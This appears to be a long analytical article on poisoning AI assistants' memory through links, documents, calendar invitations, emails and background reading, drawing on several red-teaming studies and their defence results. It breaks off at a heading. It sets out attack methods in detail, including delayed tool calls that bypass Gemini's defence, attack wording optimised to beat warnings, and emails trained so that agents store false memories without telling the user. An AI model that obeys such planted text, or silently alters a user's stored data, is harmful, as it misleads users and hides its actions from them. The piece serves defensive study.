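Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking it and to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as programs they download. It also advises them to review the assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and consider clearing all of them if they have clicked on questionable links. If a recommendation looks suspicious, Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain it and give references.

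Most of this relies on the user noticing something. Ruth might recognise an entry that calls an unfamiliar company the best supplier of oat drinks, but a line naming a recipe site she does visit could pass for her own. Clearing the memory would also delete her diet and everything else she told the assistant. Kochavi says that an assistant will usually list its memories when asked, but users in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, complain that a general summary has begun to replace the individual entries they had saved. If so, a planted line would be harder to find and remove.

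Microsoft publishes queries that security teams can use to search an organisation's emails, Teams messages and records of clicked links for suspicious prompts. The queries look for single words such as "future" and "trusted". They would catch the consent-software company's prompt, which asked for its tag "for future reference", but they would also flag a harmless request to summarise an article on the future of farming. They also don't cover every assistant's link format.

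Microsoft says it has safeguards against injected prompts in its assistant, Copilot. Copilot filters out known patterns of prompt injection, distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content, lets users see and control their saved memories, and monitors for new kinds of attack. Microsoft also says that in "multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier, but it doesn't say how many cases there were or which safeguard was responsible.

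Separating instructions from outside content should help against orders hidden in a web page or an email. It helps less against a prefilled link, unless Copilot also treats the link's text as outside content. Microsoft doesn't specify whether it does.

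## False facts about the user, planted through documents

The "Summarize with AI" buttons work only if the user clicks a link that a company has prepared. If the text is planted in a document, she only has to ask her assistant a question about the file. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, used documents to make ChatGPT, in 2024, and Gemini, in February 2025, save false facts about their user. He did not show how often the attack would succeed, which Pulipaka and colleagues measured on six language models in May 2026.

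### Rehberger's demonstrations on ChatGPT

In 2024, ChatGPT saved facts by calling a memory tool. Rehberger's post *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three ways a stranger's text could trigger that call: through a Google document that the user mentions in a chat, an uploaded image, or a web page that ChatGPT opens. The Google document contained a list of things to remember. ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. Rehberger could add dozens of false memories at once, and a planted instruction could also delete all of the user's memories.

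When the hostile text was on a web page, ChatGPT read it but at first did not call the memory tool, so Rehberger concluded that OpenAI had quietly added a defence for browsing. He got past it a few times, for example with a page containing instructions to produce a picture as well as save a memory. He found no such defence for images or connected documents.

Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue", not a security vulnerability. He disagreed because outsiders could add to or erase a user's stored data and so affect all the user's later conversations.

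His next report, in June, had more effect. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how he combined a planted memory with an older way of leaking data. The memory was an instruction to load a picture from his server with every reply and put the user's messages into the picture's address. Because ChatGPT consulted its memory in each new chat, the leak continued long after the user had left the hostile page. OpenAI's website already checked for such addresses, but its Mac app did not. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, which stopped the leak, but websites and documents could still plant false memories.

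A planted memory can do harm without leaking anything. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes one saying that the user prefers every question to be answered with a notice that ChatGPT is under maintenance. ChatGPT then gave that answer in every chat until the user deleted the entry. That user would notice that something was wrong, but Ruth might not if the entry said she preferred brand X.

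### A delayed instruction in Gemini

Gemini had a stronger defence. It generally didn't call sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing outside material. Rehberger got round this by delaying the call, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Acting as the user, he asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein. Hidden text in the document made Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts about the user if he gave a simple reply such as "yes". Gemini ended the summary by asking whether he would like to learn more. When he said yes, it stored that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and it gave the same age when he asked later.

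The defence depended on what Gemini was reading when it made the tool call. At that point it was reading a reply from its user, and the stranger's instruction had become part of Gemini's own summary of the document. Nothing in the conversation showed that the instruction came from the document.

An attentive user could have caught this in the summary, where the condition was visible, or when Gemini stored the facts and showed a notice with a link to the saved information. A user who finds a false entry can remove it, although OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), a machine-written incident entry, calls the damage permanent.

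Rehberger reported the attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the delaying technique. Google rated it an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it. He replied that the impact on one person could still be significant, since a false memory may influence their later decisions. He also expected the likelihood to rise as models handle longer texts, because users will find it harder to spot an instruction in a long answer.

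According to Techzine, Google had stopped earlier data leaks by restricting the links that Gemini could display. It did nothing more about the underlying injection once it knew of no other way to get data out. Both companies therefore acted faster against stolen data than against false data. Theft does harm at once, while a false memory may never affect an answer, so a low rating is reasonable only if planted memories seldom affect answers.

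### 700 documents and 400 later sessions

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how far they get. In terms of the write, retrieve and use steps from the first section, the full attack succeeds if

*S* = *w* × *r* × *u* = 1

where *w* is 1 if the system writes the planted fact and 0 if it doesn't, and *r* and *u* record the other two steps in the same way. The attack success rate for all three steps is the average of *S* over many attempts.

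For the write step, the researchers made 700 pairs, each combining an ordinary document with a false fact. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, emails, patents, program code and Wikipedia pages. In 500 pairs, the fact was meant to influence conversation. Examples were a liking for a brand, distrust of a competitor, a political belief, and an invented debt or illness. In the other 200, it was meant to make an agent act, for instance by uploading files to an outside address or leaving a liability clause out of job offers.

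The same hidden text surrounded the planted fact in every document. The researchers found this text by having one language model propose wordings and a second explain why the wordings failed. They then narrowed 30 promising candidates to one by testing them on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker with such a template doesn't need to know anything about the user or the rest of the document.

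In each test, the model received the document with an ordinary question about it. A write counted only if another model judged that the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning. The researchers tested both designs from the first section, the memory tool and the separate memory manager.

| Model | Tool: conversation facts written | Tool: agent facts written | Manager: conversation facts written | Manager: agent facts written |
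|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.5 stored 499 of the 500 conversation facts when it had the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, especially to facts meant for agents, although the researchers had chosen the wording that worked best on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The DeepSeek figure of 96.2% is less certain than the others because the paper's appendix twice gives 82.2% for the same test.

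The wording greatly affected how often some models stored the false facts. When the researchers put the false fact in an invented user review at the end of the document, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the conversation facts and Claude stored none, but DeepSeek still stored 79%.

When Claude stored nothing in the tool design, it explicitly refused in 42% of the conversation cases and 61% of the agent cases, typically telling the user that the document contained a hidden request. GPT-5.5 explicitly refused in at most 2% of such cases and otherwise just answered the question. Ruth would therefore learn from Claude that something was wrong with the file, while GPT-5.5 would keep the false fact out of its stored memory without warning her about the next copy of the file.

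These rates depend on the product as well as the model. The researchers imitated each provider's product, partly from leaked system prompts. GPT-5.5 stored fewer planted facts when they gave it the Claude or Gemini setup instead of its own. So the way a product presents documents and memory tools to the model affects how easily a stranger can write to memory.

The manager in this experiment received the user's question and the assistant's reply, but not the document, so it could store a planted fact only if the fact appeared in the reply. This helps explain the lower rates. The choice of manager mattered more than the choice of assistant. In a smaller test with five managers, the write rate across all six assistants ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main experiment used Flash-Lite, so a stricter manager would probably have produced lower figures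 than those in the table.

### What happened in later conversations

The researchers then ran 400 tests in new sessions without the hostile document. Half were conversations of three to six turns, and half were tasks for an agent in a simulated workspace. In half of each group, the user's request was related to the planted fact, as when Ruth asks about coffee and the assistant's memory contains a preference for brand X. The other requests were unrelated to it.

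For these tests, the researchers asked each model directly to save the false facts and used its wording. If a model refused, they used the wording of one that had agreed. They did not use the memories written during the attack because Claude would have supplied too few.

Whether a planted memory was retrieved depended mainly on the subject of the request. When a language model selected the relevant memories, it retrieved the planted one for 90–98% of related requests and no more than 19% of unrelated ones. A search by similarity of meaning was less selective. For agent tasks, it retrieved the planted memory almost every time, even when the request was unrelated, because instructions about work resemble one another. For unrelated conversations, it retrieved the planted memory in 34–44% of cases when it returned 15 memories and in 3–6% when it returned five. Retrieving fewer memories can therefore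 keep a planted fact out of unrelated chats, but it gives little protection when Ruth asks about the subject the attacker targeted.

The paper's best-known figure, 60–89%, measures use, the share of retrieved memories that led an agent to act as the attacker intended. The abstract describes it this way and the results support that, but the introduction calls it a retrieval rate. For related agent tasks, retrieval was 94–98%, and use after retrieval ranged from 60% for Claude to 89% for Gemini. The abstract omits that the figure applies only to related tasks. For unrelated tasks, use was 6–17%.

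In related conversations, the planted memory influenced the models' responses at least slightly in 42% to 85% of tests. Models often treated an invented illness or money problem as a firm requirement and changed their advice to suit it. They also recommended the planted brand when nobody had asked about brands. Across all conversations, related or not, the memory influenced DeepSeek to some degree in 45.5% of cases and strongly in 38%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 21% and 16%.

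Pulipaka and colleagues think planted facts work because they look like useful context, so an assistant can follow a false one while appearing to do exactly what the user asked. This may be why Claude, which often refused to save planted facts to memory, still used them in 69% of related conversations once they were there. GPT-5.4, which saved almost everything, used them in 42%.

### From three rates to one

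The researchers also followed each attack from the document to the later session, using the memories the attack had written. The table compares the results of these full attacks with the use rates measured separately. It covers only related requests, with a language model selecting the memories. The researchers report no full-attack figures for DeepSeek.

| Model | Use after retrieval, conversations | Full attack, conversations | Use after retrieval, agent tasks | Full attack, agent tasks |
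|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 41.0% | 83% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 58.0% | 79% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 52.0% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73.9% | 89% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 69.0% | 82% | 66.0% |

For unrelated requests, the full attack succeeded in at most 1% of conversations and 5% of agent tasks.

In the GPT-5.5 row, the full attack on conversations succeeded more often than its last step did. This is possible only because the two figures came from different tests with differently worded memories.

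The full-attack figure for GPT-5.5 comes from 100 attempts. The model wrote the planted fact in all 100, the system retrieved it in 95 of these, and it affected the answer in 58 of the 95. Each rate counts only attempts that passed the step before:

1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 = 0.58

Multiplying the separately measured rates gives a different result, 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%.

The error can be much larger, because facts that pass one step may be unusually likely, or unusually unlikely, to pass the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of an attacker's claims are plausible enough to pass all three steps and the other half fail all three. Someone who tests each step on all the claims will measure a 50% pass rate at each step and multiply the three rates to get 12.5%, but the full attack succeeds in 50% of attempts.

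Pulipaka and colleagues estimate a full-attack rate of 27.5% for Gemini with similarity search in the unrelated agent tasks, but this is probably far too high. Gemini saved 66 of 100 planted facts to memory. The model that selected memories retrieved only 12 of them, and Gemini acted on five. Similarity search retrieved all 66, but the researchers didn't measure how many Gemini then used. Instead, they applied the rate from the selected memories, 5 out of 12, to all 66. Those 12 were presumably the facts that fitted the task best, so they are a poor guide to the other 54. When the researchers put every memory in front of Gemini, it acted on only 7 of the 66.

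### Defences that worked for some models

The researchers tried four defences that change what the model reads, and measured their effect on the write step in the tool design. The simplest defence added a short warning to the model's standing instructions, telling it not to save information just because a document contained an instruction to save it. With this warning, Gemini wrote none of the planted conversation facts, but GPT-5.5 still wrote 94.6%.

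A second warning came from an automatic process that tested different wordings and revised those that failed. This warning reduced the write rate for conversation facts to 6.2% on Kimi and to 1.2% or less on the other five models. Another defence left the standing instructions unchanged and put markers around the document labelling it as untrusted. With the markers, the write rate was 4.6% on GPT-5.5 but 69.6% on GPT-5.4. Adding the simple warning to the markers lowered the rate on GPT-5.4 to 16%, but the rate on DeepSeek was still 68.2%.

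The researchers then searched for a new attack text with the defences switched on. Against the optimised warning, the new text raised Kimi's write rate from 6.2% to 64.6% and GPT-5.5's from 1.2% to 15.2%. DeepSeek's rose from 0.4% to 25.2%, though another passage in the paper gives 21.8%. Against the document markers, the search produced text that imitated the markers, which made it harder for the model to identify where the untrusted part ended. Pulipaka and colleagues call the defences brittle because a warning that protects one model can fail on another, or on the same model once the attacker adapts.

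That judgement is fair for the six as a whole but too harsh for two of them. The optimised warning and the combined defence kept Claude and Gemini at or very near zero, even against the adapted text. But the adapted text did worse than the original in several tests, so a more persistent attacker might still find a stronger attack.

The warnings did not stop users from saving facts on request. In 840 tests, the models wrote a memory in 99.9% of cases, and it matched the request in 95.1%. But in every test the user typed an explicit request to remember something. The optimised warning allows a write only after such a request, which would also prevent an assistant from saving useful details on its own. As noted earlier, direct commands accounted for only 4.64% of ChatGPT's memory updates, so this rule could disable most of its learning, though the study did not measure this effect.

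Two other methods try to detect the attack. In one, a separate language model scans each document before the assistant reads it. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the hostile documents and no harmless ones. It also located the planted passage in more than 95% of the hostile documents, so a program could cut out the passage and keep the rest. The researchers tested the scanner on 20 templates they had prepared, but they report no test in which an attacker adapted to it. Because the scanner searches for injected instructions, it might also miss a false claim that contains none.

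The other method looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity while the model reads a document. Small classifiers trained on 125 documents distinguished hostile documents from harmless ones well, and some scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested this only on models whose internals are public. Only the provider could apply it to ChatGPT or Gemini.

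The study didn't test whether users could protect themselves by reviewing or correcting the assistant's memories, or whether recording the source of each memory would help.

### How far the laboratory rates carry over

Researchers have already had this argument about MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues presented in 2025. The attacker plants records in an agent's memory by sending it queries. A January 2026 study of health-record agents questioned the idealised conditions of the original tests. MINJA is also a poor guide to the risk from documents, since a stranger can't normally hold a conversation with Ruth's assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues did not use it for comparison because it needs several turns of conversation, whereas their attacker only supplies a file.

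In their own study, half of the 700 write tests began with harmless memories, to check whether attacks that work on an empty memory fail once the user has real facts stored there. The earlier memories made little difference to most models. Across all attacks and defences in the tool design, GPT-5.5 wrote 28.5% of the conversation facts without earlier memories and 28.4% with them. Claude's rate fell somewhat, from 12.9% to 9.5%. With a memory manager, Gemini's rose from 19% to 39%, which the researchers can't explain. Ruth's years of saved preferences would probably not stop the assistant from saving a new false one.

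The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted fact in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi stored it in 22. This is good evidence that the attack works outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed on the live products, because the researchers picked cases in which it had already succeeded. The selection matters most for Claude, whose 96% here would otherwise contradict its much lower rates in the main experiment. The test also covered only the write step, in which the assistant stores the fact.

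ChatGPT's memory has also changed since then. It now builds on dreaming, the background process described in the first section, and neither of the study's two designs reproduces that process exactly. If dreaming reads only what the user and ChatGPT wrote, a planted fact would first have to appear in one of ChatGPT's replies, as with the manager in the experiment. If it also reads the attached documents, it might be easier to mislead.

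Every test began with a user who had opened a hostile document and asked about it. The full-attack rates of 41% to 73.9% for conversations also assume that the user later raises a related subject. They do not estimate how likely Ruth is to receive false advice this year, since nobody knows how many of the documents she opens contain planted facts. An attacker promoting an oat drink can improve his chances by putting the text where likely buyers will find it, such as in a collection of vegetarian recipes. Each test also counted only one later session, but a stored preference for brand X remains available every time Ruth asks about milk or coffee, until she finds and deletes it.

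## Planted emails and calendar invitations

An attack through a document can't begin until Ruth gives her assistant the file. But a personal agent that manages her email and calendar reads them without her handing it anything. A stranger can email her and, depending on her settings, may also be able to add an event to her calendar. The agent may read the email or event before she does.

Ruth's assistant learned about her Tuesday swim from her calendar. If a stranger's invitation added a weekly tasting of brand X oat drink to the same calendar, the assistant could take that for a habit too. Nobody seems to have tested an invitation that plants a false habit. The published calendar attacks plant instructions instead.

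### Calendar invitations that gave Gemini orders

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant. They used the live products, but only their own accounts. In most tests they put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. The instruction had no effect until the user asked something like "what are my next events?" Gemini then read the event titles to answer the question and followed the planted instruction.

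Google had tried to limit what such text could do. Gemini gives parts of a request to smaller agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home. Only the central model can start these agents, so an instruction in the calendar couldn't start the Google Home agent directly. But the calendar agent's output, including event titles, went back to the central model. The researchers made the instruction wait until the user said "thanks" or something similar, much as Rehberger had made his wait for a "yes". The central model then used Google Home to open the windows or turn on the boiler or the lights.

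In other tests, Gemini insulted the user, deleted an event and added a false one. On Android phones, it opened a web page that revealed roughly where the user was, sent out the titles of six meetings, and started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. The abstract describes 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but the paper reports experiments for only 11. The paper infers from these experiments that phishing and a self-spreading email would also work, and it relies on Rehberger's demonstration for false information in saved memories.

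In the test closest to planted advertising, an instruction in a calendar event made Gemini recommend a Kickstarter project and link to it after the user thanked it for reading out her events. The event itself stored the instruction, so nothing had to enter her saved memories. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) examines the Zoom attack and concludes that such an instruction can take effect whenever the user asks about her events, though this isn't guaranteed. Deleting the event should end the effect.

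A user can set Google Calendar to show all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those she has responded to by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. They add that Google warns users the "known senders" option may reveal to a sender that he isn't in their contacts, which could put people off choosing it. The option wouldn't stop invitations from a colleague or a former partner.

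### Risk ratings and Google's response

The researchers rated each scenario with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A typical attack needs only a laptop (3) and the skills of a computing graduate (2), can happen at any time (3), requires the user's email address (2), takes less than a day to prepare (3) and depends on a common request from the user (2):

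(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score reflects how easy the attack is to launch, not how often it works, and the paper gives no success rate.

The researchers combined likelihood with impact and rated four risks critical: video streaming, opened windows, stolen emails and the self-spreading email. They rated two more very high and four high, so 10 of the 14 risks, or 71%, were high or above, although the paper gives 73%. The researchers started the video stream both by invitation and by email, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, which may explain the difference.

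False and promotional information ranked near the bottom, with the Kickstarter recommendation rated medium and disinformation low. These ratings probably understate the danger. The financial impact of the recommendation is rated negligible, even though Gemini was telling the user to invest money. The assessment includes her annoyance but not what she might lose by following the advice. The disinformation rating is also inconsistent, since the impact is "minor" in the text, which would make the risk medium, but "negligible" in the table.

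Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. Google also said it had tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks with variations. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had run them on Google's products.

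The researchers estimate that their proposed defences could reduce every risk to medium or lower. The estimate comes from rescoring the likelihood of each risk as if those defences were in place, not from testing Google's defences. One proposal would stop Gemini from changing saved information after it has used a tool that brings in outside data. Another would process a request with and without the outside data and ask for the user's confirmation if the outcomes differ.

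The 2025 fixes didn't fully close this route. In January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Miggo Security had accessed private meeting data and created deceptive events by placing a dormant instruction in an invitation's description. The flaw has since been mitigated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

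### One email that changes the user file

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies MemGhost, an attack in which a single email makes an agent store a false memory without telling the user.

The main targets were agents such as OpenClaw, which keep their memory in text files, including one about the user. OpenClaw loads its core files into every session, so the agent sees a false line in one of them whatever Ruth asks, without needing the retrieve step. These agents can also check Ruth's inbox on a schedule, without a message from her, and notify her only when something seems to need her attention.

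The attacker can't see how the agent reacts, so he has only one attempt. The researchers trained a small language model to write the emails and tested them on an imitation agent. They rewarded the model for emails that changed the agent's memory without showing any sign of the change in the agent's visible reply. If Ruth asked for a summary of her inbox, she might read about a delivery and a dentist's appointment, but not that her user file now listed brand X as her usual oat drink.

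The team wrote 200 test cases and put the false memory from each directly into the memory of OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4. They kept the 108 cases in which this changed OpenClaw's behaviour, using 52 for training and 56 for testing. Because of this selection, the results overstate how often an arbitrary false claim would change its behaviour once stored. Each test used a real mail server in an isolated environment, with an invented user and one hostile email among harmless ones.

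The full attack succeeded only if the agent stored the false memory, its visible reply didn't reveal this, and the memory affected its behaviour in a new session.

| Model | Background check: stored | Background check: full attack | User asks for summary: stored | User asks for summary: full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
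| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |

For all six models, the full attack succeeded more often during background checks. The difference was largest for MiniMax, which stored almost every false memory but often included its reasoning in the reply, where the user could read it. Leaving that reasoning out would improve the product, but it can also help the attacker because the user has less chance to notice the false memory.

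Wording mattered as much as it had with documents. Simple handwritten instructions to save a claim and say nothing about it never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on Grok the plainest one achieved the full attack in 78.6% of background checks.

The emails also worked on agents built differently. With GPT-5.4 and background checks, the full attack succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw, a smaller relative of OpenClaw, and in 82.1% on Hermes. When the researchers replaced the memory files with Mem0, which must retrieve a memory before the agent can use it, the rate was 85.7% on both OpenClaw and Hermes.

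### Defences against MemGhost

Zhang and colleagues tested three existing defences. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming emails, missed 91.6% of the hostile ones. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases. AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw but only 40.4% of those on the agent that ran Claude.

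These figures may somewhat understate how well the defences work. The Meta-SecAlign rate corresponds to 53 of 108 cases, which suggests that the test included the 52 cases used to train the attacking model.

The attack was exposed more often when the user asked the agent to include in her email summary a report of what it had checked and done. The full attack then succeeded in only 1.8% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 3.6% on Hermes. It still succeeded in 19.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

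The request mostly revealed the false memories instead of preventing them. OpenClaw still stored 67.9% and Hermes 87.5%, so Ruth would have to read the report, recognise the entry as false and delete it. The researchers tested this only when the user asked for the summary herself, and a background check may produce no reply for her to read.

The study starts with the hostile email already in the inbox, so it doesn't measure how many such emails a spam filter would stop. The researchers also didn't follow the memories over weeks of use. The paper is an unfinished preprint, and a sentence about the limits of the evaluation still ends in a placeholder.

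### How "save what matters" makes a planted claim permanent

What an agent reads in the background can corrupt its memory even if the text contains no instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (March 2026). A "heartbeat" is a scheduled run in which the agent checks sources such as mail or news and continues with its tasks. In the version they tested, from 24 January 2026, heartbeats ran in the same session as the user's conversation. If the agent decided that nothing needed the user's attention, the user saw no message, but what the agent had read could remain in the session.

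Suppose Ruth plans her dinners with the agent in the afternoon. Between her messages, it reads a cooking forum where several accounts praise brand X. In the evening, she asks it to save what matters from today. She means the dinners, but the agent's record of the day also contains the forum posts, and it may save a note that brand X is the best oat drink for coffee. A week later, the agent has the note but not the posts, and nothing shows that the claim came from strangers.

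Ruth herself makes the request to save. A rule that allows memory changes only when the user asks for them, like the optimised warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, might therefore let the planted claim through.

The experiment used an isolated copy of Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment. Five agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities, were each shown nine false claims that recommended software versions with known security flaws, risky products from invented financial services, or academic papers that didn't exist. The agent read a post during a heartbeat, then did some unrelated tasks for the user. Next, the user either made one of four requests to save or made none. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agent a task where the claim could mislead it.

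The table gives averages over the three subjects for runs without web search in the later task. In the first pair of columns, the agent read only the planted post. In the second pair, that post was one of 20 it read.

| What the user asked | Planted post alone: saved | Planted post alone: misled later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about saving | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
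| Jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Save what you learned today | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Review the session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The request to review the entire session produced the highest rates, but few users would phrase a request so thoroughly. "Save everything important" is closer to ordinary speech. Its save rate was 64.4% when the agent had read only the planted post and 13.3% when it had also read 19 harmless ones. The 13.3% rate is a better guide to everyday browsing. It is also lower than the rate for the milder request above it, but with five agents and nine claims, the difference is only about two runs.

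Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can choose what to save without being asked before it shortens a long session. The zeros in the first row therefore don't show that an agent is safe if its user never asks it to save anything.

In a separate single-session test, agreement among the commenters influenced the agents more than the poster's authority did. An attacker can easily produce such agreement with several accounts. Personality also mattered, because when a moderator wrote the post and the commenters approved, the agent set up to be bold was misled in 61.1% of cases and the sceptical one in 16.7%.

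Web search reduced the later effect of the saved claims, from 75.6% to 42.2% after the strongest request. It would help less with a false claim about Ruth herself, since the agent can't look up online which oat drink she prefers.

A fix proposed in February 2026 removes from the session record any heartbeat runs that had nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and the user's conversation share a session, but they didn't repeat the experiment with the fix. They suggest running heartbeats separately, recording the source of each memory and showing users more of what happens in the background, but they tested none of these measures. They also list email and calendar invitations among the sources a heartbeat may read, though their save rates apply only to the simulated discussion site.

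### What the user does, what she sees and how long it lasts

| | Invitations to Gemini | MemGhost emails | Posts read during heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where researchers tested it | Live Google products, on their own accounts | Real agent software, with invented users and mailboxes | Real agent software, on a copy of a discussion site |
| What the user must do | Ask about her events or mail, and in many cases then reply | Nothing at the time if the agent checks mail by itself; otherwise ask for a summary | Ask the agent to save something from the session |
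| What she can see | The event in her calendar and Gemini's odd behaviour | Usually an ordinary summary or no message | Often nothing of what the agent read |
| How long the effect can last | While Gemini keeps reading the event | Until someone corrects the memory; tested in one later session | Until someone corrects the memory; tested in one later session |

Only the attacks on Gemini involved a live consumer product, and they have no reported success rates. The percentages for the other two come from test environments that the researchers built, so they can't show how often people's own agents store false memories. Those two rates also aren't comparable with each other, because MemGhost used emails optimised for the attack and the heartbeat study used ordinary-looking posts.

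The attacks also differ in how the user can undo them. If Ruth finds the strange event in her calendar, deleting it also deletes the instruction. Deleting a MemGhost email leaves the false line in her user file, and she may never have seen the forum post. In the last two cases, she has to find the memory itself.

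## Shopping assistants: from a false preference to a purchase

Suppose Ruth never finds the false line, and her user profile still lists brand X as her preferred oat drink. She asks her assistant to add an oat drink for her coffee to the grocery order. The false preference can now affect what the assistant searches for, which products it compares, how it ranks them, what it tells her and what it buys.

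No published experiment seems to follow a planted preference through all of these stages to a payment. The closest one, *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), stops at the assistant's recommendation. Most research on AI shoppers changes the shop's pages, not the assistant's memory. Such research can show how easily an agent's choice shifts and how much money the shift is worth, but not how often a planted memory would cause one.

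### Search terms

A remembered brand can become a search term, like the remembered diet in a restaurant search. The assistant searches for "brand X oat drink for coffee" instead of "oat drink for coffee", and the shop returns mostly brand X. Ruth can notice this if the assistant shows her its query, or if she wonders why most of the results come from one company.

Yu and colleagues hid shoppers' preferences in long conversation histories and asked a GPT-5 agent to find matching products among more than 1.2 million from the shopping site Lazada. The agent failed in 69 of 200 tasks, and it seldom recovered from a wrong preference. In the two largest groups of failures, it recommended products without checking whether their attributes or seller met the user's needs. An agent that begins with the wrong brand may therefore not notice the mistake when it reads the product page.

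In their own agent design, the agent consults its memory, tells the user which preferences it found, and asks her to confirm them before it searches for products. This is probably Ruth's best chance to catch the false line, because she knows whether a claim about herself is true, and every later stage shows her products instead.

The questions an assistant asks can also affect what a shopper buys. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study a platform that asks only about a feature on which its favoured product does well. Even if the shopper answers truthfully, a recommender that follows her answer can pick a worse product, because the platform didn't ask about the feature she values more. A planted preference might have a similar effect, because an assistant whose memory already lists a preferred brand for Ruth has less reason to ask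 whether she cares about price or added sugar.

### The shortlist

Agents often stop looking early, so the first results matter a lot. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with a single best product. Agents shopped in a neutral version of each marketplace and in one that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, low-stock notices and costs that appear late. The products, prices and requests were the same in both. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of runs with the sales techniques. The most robust of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

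The techniques that changed where products appeared did the most damage. On the general shopping site, Sol bought the best product every time with all eight techniques switched off, but only 63.3% of the time with sponsored placement alone and 75.0% with biased search ranking alone. In a further test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought the product. Afterward, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. Since agents had already been finding the product in most runs, the slot must also have changed how they judged it.

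More reasoning helped Sol, which reached 90.0% at high effort on the same site with all the techniques switched on. But in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, it never went past the first page and never bought the best product in 50 runs. In the neutral version of that shop, it bought the best product 90% of the time.

None of these agents had a false memory, but a search for "brand X oat drink" would fill the first page with brand X, and an agent that stops there has hardly compared anything. Ruth may see a shortlist of three brand X cartons and one rival. She would find that odd only if she knew what else the supermarket sells, so she would have to ask for other brands or visit the shop's website herself.

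### The ranking

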